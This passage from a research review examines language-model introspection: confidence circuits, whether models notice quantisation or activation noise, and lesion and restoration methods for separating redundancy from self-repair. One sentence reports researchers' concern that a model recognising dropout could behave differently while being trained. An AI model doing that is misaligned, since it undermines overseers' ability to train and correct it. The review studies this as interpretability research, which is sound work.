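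Current evidence suggests that detection and naming rely on partly different mechanisms, but nobody has shown a double dissociation between them. One half of that pattern comes from altering features in Gemma, and the other from changing how long an injection lasts in Qwen. A convincing demonstration would need two lesions in the same model, including one that impairs naming after the injection has stopped but leaves detection intact.

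### Does a model's confidence come from the same place as its answer?

An injected concept is an artificial state, but in ordinary use a model needs to estimate whether it knows an answer. Researchers can check that estimate against the model's accuracy.

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce factual answers also produce an estimate of how likely those answers are to be correct. They had eight models answer each question 32 times and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the share of correct answers from the last layer's activity. Then they zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time and compared the fall in accuracy with the change in the probe's estimate. These changes were more closely related than chance would predict in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. In the median case, the size of the change in the estimate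 explained about a third of the variation in accuracy.

Removing one layer often has little effect on larger models, so the researchers also removed random groups of layers, giving each layer a 20% chance of removal, and used regression to infer each layer's contribution. In all but one combination, the layers that mattered for accuracy again tended to matter for the model's estimate. In 27 of the 38 combinations, the average estimate after a single ablation predicted the damaged model's accuracy better than chance.

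We would expect this result if the estimate depended on the knowledge itself. But zeroing an early MLP layer can destroy a model's ability to produce language, and then both scores change for reasons unrelated to confidence. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also measured the probe rather than the models' statements, and information that a probe can extract from the last layer may never affect what a model says.

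*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence doesn't depend directly on the state that produces its answer. Replacing activations with their average at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence. Doing the same at the line break just after the answer partly disrupted it. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.

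These findings are compatible with those of Teplica and colleagues. Like a weight lesion, zeroing a layer affects every token, so it can damage the model's answer at one position and its assessment of that answer at another. The same layers could produce both at different times.

Two further experiments support the paper's suggestion that the estimate can reach the statement by more than one route:

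- **Prompt length.** The researchers stopped the position where Gemma gives its rating from attending to the line break. With long instructions in between, this had no effect. With a short prompt, up to about 21% of ratings changed, compared with about 10% when they blocked a neighbouring token instead. In the long prompt, the estimate could probably travel through the tokens of the instructions. The prompts also used different rating scales, however, so length may not be the only cause.
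- **Written reasoning.** Magistral, a model that reasons in text before answering, didn't show the expected disruption when the researchers averaged out the activations at the line break. The paper attributes this to information about confidence in the written reasoning, which gives the model other sources to draw on.

If so, the wording of the question can affect whether a component looks necessary for a self-report, even in the same model.

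A third study found components that were not redundant. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for an answer and then for a confidence rating from 0 to 99. They measured confidence as the average logit for high ratings minus the average logit for low ones. To find the components that make the models confident in wrong answers, they used cases in which substituting the right answer made the model much less confident. They then replaced components' outputs with their values from the run with the right answer.

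In Qwen, replacing the ten highest-ranked components together lowered a score of about 10 by 8.5, while the effects of replacing them one at a time added up to about 20.3. When components form a chain, their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their individual effects. If A feeds B and B feeds C, replacing any one of them breaks the same path, so adding up the three effects counts that path three times. Zhao and colleagues explain their result in roughly this way. Redundancy among the components would instead make the joint effect larger than the sum.

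They also removed the 3,000 most important connections between components, fewer than 0.6% of the total, and lost 74 to 79% of the confidence signal. They argue that more of the signal would have survived if the models had substantial backups. The result is reasonable evidence against large backups outside the circuit, but the 3,000 connections might include some backups, which the removal would have disabled too. The search also ranked connections partly by gradients in runs where everything was working, which can miss dormant backups.

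These ratings may not be self-knowledge. Zhao and colleagues report that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right. They suggest that the circuit may add confidence by default and is poorly connected to the parts that retrieve facts. In Gemma 3 27B, however, stated confidence did distinguish right from wrong answers to some extent. When shown a right and a wrong answer, the model rated the right one higher about 71% of the time. The results may differ because the models differ in size, or because Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit only in cases of misplaced confidence.

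Weakening the circuit brought the ratings much closer to the models' accuracy. In Llama, on one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 57 percentage points to about 2. But a model that is right a fifth of the time could close the gap completely by rating every answer 20, which wouldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

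## Do models notice that they have been damaged?

Unlike an injected concept, damage usually adds no meaningful signal to a model's activations, so the model can't recognise it by its content. If a model could still tell that it was damaged, it would have a reason to doubt its own claims about what it can do.

### Rounding the weights

Engineers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. A 16-bit weight can take tens of thousands of values, an 8-bit weight only 256 and a 4-bit weight only 16. Rounding changes weights throughout the network and, like a weight lesion, it affects every input and every token.

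Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested whether four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell that their weights were less precise. They asked three questions, each in 240 wordings:

- Does the model contain any internal modification?
- Does it use quantised weights?
- Are its weights 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit?

For the first two questions, the prompt said that both answers were equally likely.

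None of the models could reliably answer whether they had been quantised. The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B answered more often that it was quantised, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B barely changed, and the answers varied widely with the rounding method. The researchers think these shifts probably came from a general loss of performance rather than awareness of it.

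They also put one of the model's own answers to a benchmark question into the conversation before asking. Some stroke patients recognise their paralysis after watching themselves on video, but showing the models their own answers didn't consistently help.

The 8-bit result is less striking than it sounds because three of the models had almost no impairment to notice. Rounding to 8 bits changed their average scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test, by 0.2 points or less, although "16-bit" was still the wrong answer. The 4-bit versions are a better test because they lost 1.3 to 15.7 points on average. One version of Qwen3-32B, which simply rounded each weight to the nearest available value, lost 43.3 of the original model's 69.1 points. Yet Qwen3-32B's reports of quantisation hardly changed when averaged over the rounding methods.

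### A trace in the activations

Izawa and colleagues then looked for signs of quantisation that the models might have used. They gave the three versions of each model the same prompts and trained a linear probe to identify the version from its activations at the last prompt token. Before the first quantised layer, the probe was right a third of the time, which is chance. Just after that layer it was almost always right, and its accuracy stayed above 80% to the end of the network. The direction of the activation vectors carried this information. A probe given only their length reached about 60% at best.

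The models' answers contained much less information. When the unquantised model read answers from all three versions, a probe on its activations identified which version wrote them just under 40% of the time. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe did somewhat better on answers from the 4-bit version (47.6%).

The probe had a much easier task than the model. It learned from thousands of labelled examples of all three versions, and almost any fixed change to the weights should shift the activations consistently. The model had no other version to compare itself with, and its training had never rewarded it for detecting such a shift.

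Could training supply what was missing? Izawa and colleagues first trained the unquantised models to recognise quantisation from text:

| Task | Chance | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the bit-width behind one answer | 33% | 35–39% |
| Pick the answer with a given bit-width from two | 50% | 58–64% |
| Pick the answer with a given bit-width from three | 33% | 61–63% |

The models improved mainly at spotting text from a 4-bit version when it was shown next to text from a more precise version. They had little success when shown only a single answer, which is all a damaged model normally has.

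Training on activations worked much better, but only within narrow limits. The researchers added the same small set of trainable weights to all three versions of a model and trained those weights so that each version would state its correct bit-width. The prompts were identical, so the answer could come only from the activations. All four models reached 100% accuracy, even on wordings they hadn't seen in training. In a control with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy never rose above chance.

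When the researchers switched to unfamiliar rounding methods, the trained models called every 8-bit version "16-bit". Changing how many weights shared a scaling factor also sharply reduced accuracy, even with the familiar method. Training on two methods didn't solve the problem. The models had learned to label particular traces of rounding rather than recognise a loss of precision. After the training, even the 16-bit versions were more likely to describe themselves as quantised or abnormal.

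### Sham runs and random changes

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models on changes to their activations rather than their weights. In each trial, Ferrara ran a model on a benchmark question, altered something inside it, usually the residual stream at layer 16, and asked whether its computation had changed. The framework compares these runs with three others:

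- **Sham runs.** Nothing changes inside the model. Mistral 7B claimed a change in 94.9% of altered runs, which looks impressive until one learns that it did so in 89.5% of sham runs too.
- **Matched random changes.** Ferrara alters the same site in a random direction, just strongly enough to disturb the output as much as the targeted change does. If the model reports both equally often, it may be reacting to disturbance in general.
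- **A text-only observer.** An unaltered copy of the model sees only the visible text and answers the same question. If it does as well as the altered model, the altered model could have inferred the change from the text.

Ferrara used AUROC to measure how well scores for "something changed" distinguished altered runs from sham runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. The result was about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

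That figure comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. In a smaller test of all eight, discrimination was also at chance, but that test had only 508 usable pairs, with only 10 of them from one model. Ferrara also tested three models with changes to attention heads and to other layers, and again found no clear discrimination.

### Why "not significant" isn't enough

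An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are compatible with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A small study can easily fail to reject that hypothesis even if the model has a useful ability, while a very large study can reject it because of an effect too small to matter. The second problem arose here, since the 95% interval for *d′*, another measure of discrimination, excluded zero but ran only from 0.0017 to 0.0062.

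Ferrara therefore used an equivalence test, which asks whether the data can rule out an effect larger than some margin:

1. Choose a margin δ on either side of chance.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true AUROC is at least 0.5 + δ.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is at most 0.5 − δ.
4. If the data reject both, conclude that the true value lies between those limits.

Instead of choosing δ in advance, Ferrara calculated the smallest margin that would pass:

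δ = (AUROC − 0.5) + *z* × standard error

The estimate was 0.07 percentage points above chance, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.022 points. At the 5% level, where *z* is 1.645, δ is 0.07 + 1.645 × 0.022, or about 0.11 points. At the stricter 0.0001 level, it is about 0.15 points. An advantage of 0.1 points would order one more pair in a thousand correctly, which would be useless for monitoring a model. A non-significant result alone couldn't have shown that the effect was this small.

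The margin accounts for sampling error but not for scoring decisions. Some runs produced no usable answer, more often after an alteration, and Ferrara left out the pairs containing them. Counting the failed answers as "no change" would have moved *d′* from 0.004 to −0.122, a far bigger shift than the interval suggests. Neither scoring method gives any evidence that the models detected the changes, but the true uncertainty is larger than 0.15 points.

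### Could the test have detected anything?

As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report changes in 400 random directions and tested it on 100 new ones. The model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the procedure can register accurate reports. However, the control replaced activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, whereas the tests at different strengths scaled existing activations, so the changes in the main experiment may not have been equally noticeable.

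At the altered layer, linear probes distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B. A few layers later, they made no errors on the 48 test examples. Ferrara concludes that the information was present but didn't reach the models' answers.

The alteration did affect Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence. In the smaller test, the model said that nothing had changed in every usable altered and sham run, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But its average stated confidence was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs, and confidence alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647. As in the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied, reading only the answers would have missed an effect. The drop in confidence doesn't necessarily mean that the model noticed the alteration, which may have made it less certain of any answer.

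The random changes also complicate the null result. GLM-4-9B claimed a change in about 7% of targeted runs and 5% of sham runs, but in 38% of runs with a random change. In seven of the eight models, random changes produced more such claims than targeted ones. Ferrara takes this to mean that the models respond to disturbance, not to what specifically was altered. But a model that notices damage would also be expected to respond to disturbance. These rates are still weak evidence that the models notice damage, because Ferrara didn't ask unrelated questions to check whether the random changes made the models say yes to everything.

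The random changes may also have been more disruptive. Ferrara closely matched the effects of the two kinds of change only in Qwen2.5-7B, where the amounts by which they disturbed the output differed by about 1% or less. In Mistral 7B, the random change disturbed the output about 40% more. In the other six models, Ferrara matched only the size of the vectors.

The text-only observer was also a weak control. In the main experiments, the model answered before writing anything else, so the observer could see only the prompt. The largest model had just under 15 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the much larger models that companies now deploy.

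### Models that can locate a disturbance

In other experiments, models have clearly succeeded. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for a single sentence, in every layer, in eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They used either dropout or Gaussian noise, neither of which has any meaning of its own. Dropout switches off random activations, so it is in effect a temporary, scattered ablation. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every activation.

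When the researchers disturbed one of two sentences in a prompt strongly enough, all the models could say which one with around 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. The models might have been drawn to the disturbed sentence whatever the question, so Fornasiere and colleagues also asked easy questions about the text, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would have got only half of these right. The researchers limited later experiments to strengths at which each model still answered at least 95% of them correctly.

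The models had more trouble when they saw a single sentence and had to say whether anything had disturbed it. With no disturbance, none said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength in the range, most said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 96% for noise. The models never said yes more than 17.1% of the time to questions whose answer was obviously no, such as whether an English sentence was in French, so a general push towards yes can't explain the rise.

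Two Qwen models could partly tell the disturbances apart. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the word "dropout" whatever the researchers had done. But when they offered "masking" and "jitter" instead, it correctly chose "jitter" for strong noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. According to their documentation, the models hadn't encountered either disturbance in training. Fornasiere and colleagues don't know how the models connect the effect to the right word. Some developers use dropout only in training, so the researchers worry that a model able to recognise it could behave differently when it is being trained.

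Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, made the location task harder and varied the layer at which they made the change. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while the researchers added a vector, four times as long as a typical activation, to the words of one sentence. The model then had to name that sentence. It was right 89.6% of the time when the vector was added at layer 0 and 37.7% of the time at layer 6, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The model has 64 layers, so most of them remain to process a signal added at layer 6, and lost depth alone probably can't explain the drop.

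Rubin and colleagues also followed the model through training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model's answers were still at chance. The probe reached 37.2% even before training, when the weights were random. An untrained network can't report anything, so a successful probe doesn't show whether a model's reporting pathway is failing or never developed.

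### Why do the results differ?

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues | Precision of weights, on every token | Whether the model was modified or quantised, and its bit-width | No reliable awareness |
| Ferrara | Activations, mostly at layer 16 | Whether anything had changed | Chance |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Activations in every layer, for one sentence | Which of two sentences, or whether one was disturbed | Success at locating, mixed success at detecting |
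| Rubin and colleagues | Activations in one layer, for one sentence | Which of nine sentences | 89.6% or 37.7%, depending on the layer |

The choice of model can't fully explain the mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B could locate dropout and noise, but Ferrara found that its answers were at chance, and Izawa and colleagues found that quantisation barely affected its reports. Qwen3-32B could distinguish noise from dropout but didn't reliably report its own quantisation.

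Whether a model appears to notice a disturbance probably depends a great deal on the task. A yes-or-no question measures the model's willingness to claim a disturbance as well as its sensitivity to one, so a reluctant model may answer no but still be able to pick the more disturbed of two sentences. Olmo 3.1 32B, for example, located disturbances accurately but rarely said yes when asked about a single sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues traced this to a stage of its training that made it more inclined to say no whenever it was unsure, without making it less sensitive.

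In the experiments by Fornasiere, Rubin and their colleagues, a model locating the disturbance could compare the disturbed part of the prompt with the rest, which passed through the network undisturbed. Quantisation affects every token, including the question, so the model has no normally processed text to compare against. This is the main reason to doubt that a model that can locate noise would notice a weight lesion.

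Results also depend on the strength and layer of the intervention. Fornasiere and colleagues found a suitable range of strengths for each model, and Rubin and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which the finished model did best. Ferrara tested most models at one strength and one layer. OLMo's accuracy changed a lot between two layers, so a failure at layer 16 can't establish that a model would fail at every layer.

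### Noticing damage or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues object that success on such tasks may show only that a model can detect anomalies, since the models they tested often mistook manipulative prompts for injections. Llama 3.1 70B detected real injections well when its only other option was "no intervention". When it could also choose "manipulated text", it performed near chance and mostly chose "intervention on its internal states".

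They also argue that behavioural tests alone cannot establish introspection in a strong sense. A model that classifies a film review as positive relies on its internal representation of the review, but nobody would call that introspection. On their view, introspection requires a second process that takes the first as its subject, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find it.

The objection applies only partly to the work on dropout and noise. Fornasiere and colleagues left the text unchanged, and in most models they ruled out that the model simply picks the sentence to which it assigns a lower probability. A general sense that something is odd also wouldn't be enough to distinguish noise from dropout, since both are odd. But Fornasiere and colleagues didn't include a sentence with scrambled letters among the options. A disturbed sentence might affect the later layers much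 as a badly written one does, and the models might then confuse the two.

Confusing strange input with damage would matter for reports of damage even if one doesn't require a second process. A model that says it is damaged whenever its input is strange would give false alarms on strange prompts. When the model was damaged, its report would depend on the damage, but a user couldn't tell whether the damage or a strange prompt had caused the report.

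### Asking about a lost ability

None of these experiments removed a particular ability. No published study seems to have removed an ability, confirmed the loss and then asked the model whether it still had that ability. In the closest case, from *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, a damaged Llama-2-13B-chat responded that it knew the story of Cinderella but couldn't tell it. But the researchers had selected for that combination, and the damage wasn't specific to storytelling.

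*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes work by Vaugrante and colleagues, who found that models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning made them so, and as less harmful after retraining corrected them. But zeroing weights, unlike fine-tuning, can't teach a model a new description of itself.

Researchers already have methods intended to remove single abilities. *SCALPEL* (2026) edited the weights of a small Llama model to remove each of 24 abilities in turn, then measured the target ability, general ability and how well the model predicted text. Asking each edited model about the missing ability would be a small addition to these tests.

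It is difficult to make sure that the ability is really gone. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested several methods on factual recall and programming and found that none removed an ability selectively and durably. Some models refused to answer direct questions but could still identify the right answer from a list or in a yes-or-no question. After gentler edits to a model's skill in the programming language Perl, eight training examples restored at least half of the lost performance. A study of self-reports wouldn't need the removal to survive retraining, but if a model can still recognise the right answers, its claim to know them may be partly true.

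## Which experiments can tell independence, redundancy and self-repair apart?

An unchanged "yes" after a lesion fits all five toy circuits, since removing component A leaves the margin of "yes" over "no" at 2 in each. Under independence only B matters, and under redundancy A and B are each enough. Under self-repair B becomes active only when A fails, and in the counterweight circuit C cancels A. Further experiments give different margins:

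| Intervention | Independence | Redundancy | Self-repair | Counterweight | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove A, hold B at its intact value | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove C | – | – | – | 4 | – |
| Switch off the reported state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### Removing more than one component

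Removing B alone leaves a margin of 0 under independence and 2 under redundancy or self-repair. Removing both A and B leaves 0 in all three cases. The redundant and self-repairing circuits have the same margin after every possible lesion of A and B, so lesion outcomes alone can't tell them apart.

Independence and the counterweight circuit also give the same results for every lesion of A and B. They differ only when the researcher removes C, which raises the margin to 4. In a real example of this kind, removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection of injected concepts.

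In a real model, where most effects are partial, the useful quantity is the damage that the separate lesions don't explain:

interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B

This interaction is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0 under independence and 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 under redundancy or self-repair. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured it in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. Removing one backup head reduced performance by 0.05 logits when the name movers were intact and by 0.31 after they were removed, an interaction of 0.26. But for three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, the interaction was at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their direct contribution to the answer, which can grow without the total effect growing.

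Larger lesions don't always do more damage. In the same study, removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the output towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one when it is removed.

A joint lesion with no effect doesn't prove independence either. If a third component can also produce the whole answer, removing A and B leaves the margin at 2. To find this redundancy, the researcher would have to guess which other component to remove.

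### Freezing later components

To separate redundancy from self-repair, the researcher removes A and holds B at the value it had in the intact run. Under redundancy B was already contributing 2, so holding it there changes nothing. Under self-repair B was contributing 0, so the margin falls to 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a measure of how much repair a component *u* carries after the removal of a set *S*:

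repair(*u* | *S*) = margin with *S* removed − margin with *S* removed and *u* frozen

For B, this gives 2 − 2 = 0 under redundancy and 2 − 0 = 2 under self-repair. In GPT-2 small, freezing the eight heads whose importance had grown most after the name movers were removed caused a loss of 0.90 logits. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, but the spread between sets of prompts was 0.37, so a single random set of heads is a poor control.

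If the frozen component is a relay that passes on A's signal, freezing it at its intact value restores the signal that the lesion removed, so the margin rises and the measured repair is negative. If a researcher freezes everything after A, including both relays and backups, their opposite effects can cancel and hide a real repair.

Researchers also can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight by freezing alone. In the counterweight circuit, removing A and holding C at −2 gives a margin of 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, the same as freezing B gives under self-repair. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to remove the component that was frozen from an otherwise intact model. Removing a dormant backup leaves the margin at 2, while removing the counterweight raises it to 4.

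Graded doses can also separate redundancy from self-repair, but only if the researcher records B's output. Halving A leaves the margin at 2 in all five circuits, but B's output stays at 2 under redundancy and rises from 0 to 1 under self-repair.

Researchers should vary every known source of the signal together. In the three models where Ahmad and colleagues found two core neurons, changing both affected more of the later units than changing either one. At low doses, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, because when only one neuron is changed, the other keeps supplying part of the signal.

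### Changing the reported state

No lesion changes a fixed answer, but a researcher who sees no effect may have removed the wrong components. Researchers can detect a fixed answer without a lesion by changing the state that the report is about and checking whether the report changes. This is easy with an injected concept, because the researcher can leave the injection out. It is harder to change a skill without also teaching the model something about itself.

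The 0 under self-repair in the table assumes that B also depends on the state. If B raises the margin to 2 whenever A is low, whatever the reason, the model will answer "yes" even when the state is absent, so its report will be no more informative than a fixed answer.

The same test is worth repeating after the lesion. If the damaged model outputs "yes" whether or not the state is present, something has restored the answer but not the self-knowledge.

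### Restoring a component

The researcher can also start from a run in which the state is absent and give one component the value it has when the state is present. The margins are then as follows:

| Component restored | Independence | Redundancy | Self-repair | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two restorations separate redundancy from self-repair, because a dormant backup has no signal to restore. They also solve the problem of the unknown third component. If restoring A alone brings back the "yes", A carries enough of the signal, no matter how many other components also do.

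Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the general pattern with three kinds of logic gate. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so removing inputs one at a time can miss some of them, but restoring them one at a time finds them all. In an AND gate, every input is necessary, so removal finds them all, but restoration can miss some. In an ADDER gate, the inputs' contributions add up, so either method works. They therefore run both searches and classify each connection by which search finds it. This classification depends on matching the two searches' cut-offs, because otherwise an ADDER gate can look like an OR or AND gate.

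Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the gap between the two measurements as an equation:

loss from removing A = gain from restoring A + interaction with the rest of the model

Under redundancy, this equation becomes 0 = 2 + (−2). One name mover in GPT-2 small comes close to the toy case. Restoring it gained 2.575 logits, but removing it lost only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. The heads that detect a repeated name show the opposite pattern, gaining almost nothing when restored alone because they work through later heads that also need other input.

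How much removal and restoration disagree depends on the prompts. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). When the original prompts were sentences about Mary and John and the comparison prompts used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Very similar prompts produce only small changes inside the model, so interactions such as redundancy may be too small to detect.

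### Dividing the credit

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed using the Shapley value to summarise many lesions. The two-region version given earlier for brain lesions is a special case of this formula:

value of *i* = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

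Here *n* is the number of components, |*S*| is the number in the set *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the margin when only the components in *S* are intact. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the components in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in the margin when *i* is added to *S*.

With two components, *S* is either empty or contains only B, and each case has a weight of ½. A's value is therefore:

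- **Independence:** ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0
- **Redundancy:** ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 1
- **Self-repair:** ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 1

The value can't separate redundancy from self-repair, because it uses only lesion outcomes, which are identical for the two. In the three-component counterweight circuit, A gets 1, B gets 2 and C gets −1. The values add up to the intact margin of 2 in every case. With a fixed answer, the margin would still be 2 with every component removed, so that 2 would have to be subtracted first, and every component would then get 0.

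A component that adds nothing to any set always has a Shapley value of zero, a property listed in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025). But a component that helps in some sets and does equal harm in others can also average out at zero, so the results for each set are worth keeping.

*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied the method to an experiment on worms that move towards attractive chemicals. Other researchers had used a laser to destroy various combinations of pairs of sensory neurons. One pair, ASH, had a negative value, so on average the worms did better without it. Later work suggests this is because ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

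### What joint lesions cost

The number of lesion combinations doubles with each component. The eight neuron pairs in the worm study have 256 combinations, and the experimenters had tested 31 of them. Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rest, and it explained 65 to 80% of the variance in the results, depending on the chemical. Errors in the predictions partly cancel in the average unless they are systematic. The 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit have about 67 million combinations, and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. A researcher can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orderings, but usually has to narrow the search first.

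Joint damage may also impair the model's general language ability. *Conditional Co-Ablation* checked this by removing the name movers and eight further heads, then measuring how far the model's predictions on unrelated text diverged from those of the intact model. The divergence was 0.14 for the eight heads that the method ranked highest, but 0.86 for the next eight. A large fall in the margin after removing the next eight would therefore be poor evidence that they were backups.

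The third problem is that the replacement activations may never occur in normal use. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces. Values from real runs are safer, but combining values from different runs can create the same problem. Doubling A would distinguish redundancy from self-repair, since the margin would be 2 under redundancy and 4 under self-repair, but A might never reach that value in normal use.

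### A worked design

Macar and colleagues left open whether attention is redundant in the mechanism behind Gemma 3 27B's reports of injected thoughts, or whether that mechanism runs mainly through MLP layers. The following design addresses this question. Its effect size and spread are invented, and a pilot study would have to supply real values.

**Measure.** The researcher injects a concept at layer 37, asks whether the model detects an injected thought, and records the margin of "yes" over "no" at the first word of the answer. The injection effect is this margin minus the margin for the same wording without an injection. A lesion that raises both margins equally leaves the effect unchanged. The question should keep its usual open form, because a rigid answer format suppressed detection in this model. Suppose the effect averages 2 logits in the intact model.

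**Lesions.** Group A is the attention layers from 38 to 44, between the injection and the MLP layer that had the largest effect on detection. Group B is the attention layers from 45 to 61. To remove a group, the researcher gives its layers the outputs they had for the same wording without an injection. This deletes information about the injection but leaves the model able to read the question. The runs are:

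1. Remove A, then B, then both.
2. In runs without an injection, restore A alone and then B alone to their values from an injection run.
3. Remove A and look for responders, the later heads and MLP neurons that now push harder towards "yes". Then remove A again with the responders frozen at their intact values.
4. Remove the responders from an otherwise intact model.
5. Zero the output matrices of the heads in A, as a weight lesion.

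Every lesion needs control runs without an injection, and unrelated yes-or-no questions that the intact model answers with similar confidence. The researcher also removes random groups of heads that match A in number, depth and overall change to the output, and measures the damage to predictions on unrelated text. As a positive control, returning the 200 gate features to their uninjected activity should sharply reduce the effect, since it removed about three quarters of detections in the original study. If it doesn't, the measure is too insensitive for a null result to be informative.

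**Sample size.** The concept is the unit to count, because detection rates vary so much between concepts. Repeating the same prompt and concept adds nothing, since the model computes the same logits each time. Supporting independence requires an equivalence test. Suppose a change of less than 0.2 logits, a tenth of the intact effect, counts as negligible, and the change varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 1 logit. For a 90% chance of passing at the 5% level when the true change is zero, the number of concepts is

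*n* = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 1² / 0.2² ≈ 271

With 100 concepts, the smallest margin with the same chance of passing would be about 0.33 logits. Macar and colleagues used 500 concepts, so the researcher could find the responders on 200 and test on the other 300, as Zou and colleagues did when they kept separate concepts for testing. Showing independence requires passing several equivalence tests at once, so 271 concepts is a minimum.

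Each of the 300 test concepts needs its own wording, because sham runs inject no concept and would otherwise all be identical. If none of the 300 sham runs produces a false "yes", the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%.

**Results.** Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Independence of A | Removing A changes the effect by less than 0.2 logits, whether or not B is intact, and restoring A alone does nothing |
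| Redundancy | Removing A or B does little and removing both does a lot; restoring either one brings back much of the effect; freezing later components makes no difference |
| Self-repair | Removing A does little until the responders are frozen; removing the responders from the intact model does nothing |
| Counterweight | Removing A does little until the responders are frozen; removing the responders from the intact model raises the effect |
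| Fixed answer | The margin is the same with and without an injection, even before any lesion |

Gemma's answers already rule out a fixed answer for most concepts. For the few concepts it never detected, the margin would show whether the injection had no influence or too little to change the answer. The last layers are a sensible place to look for counterweights, because the signal faded there in the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied.

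Self-repair and redundancy may well each offset part of the loss. In that case, the restoration runs are the most useful, because they show how much of the effect each group can produce without the other.

The weight lesion comes last because it is the hardest to interpret. If replacing A's outputs does little but zeroing its weights removes the effect, A probably does something else that the report needs, such as helping the model process the question. The zeros might also have disrupted later layers. Either way, the weight lesion would not show that A carries information about the injected thought.
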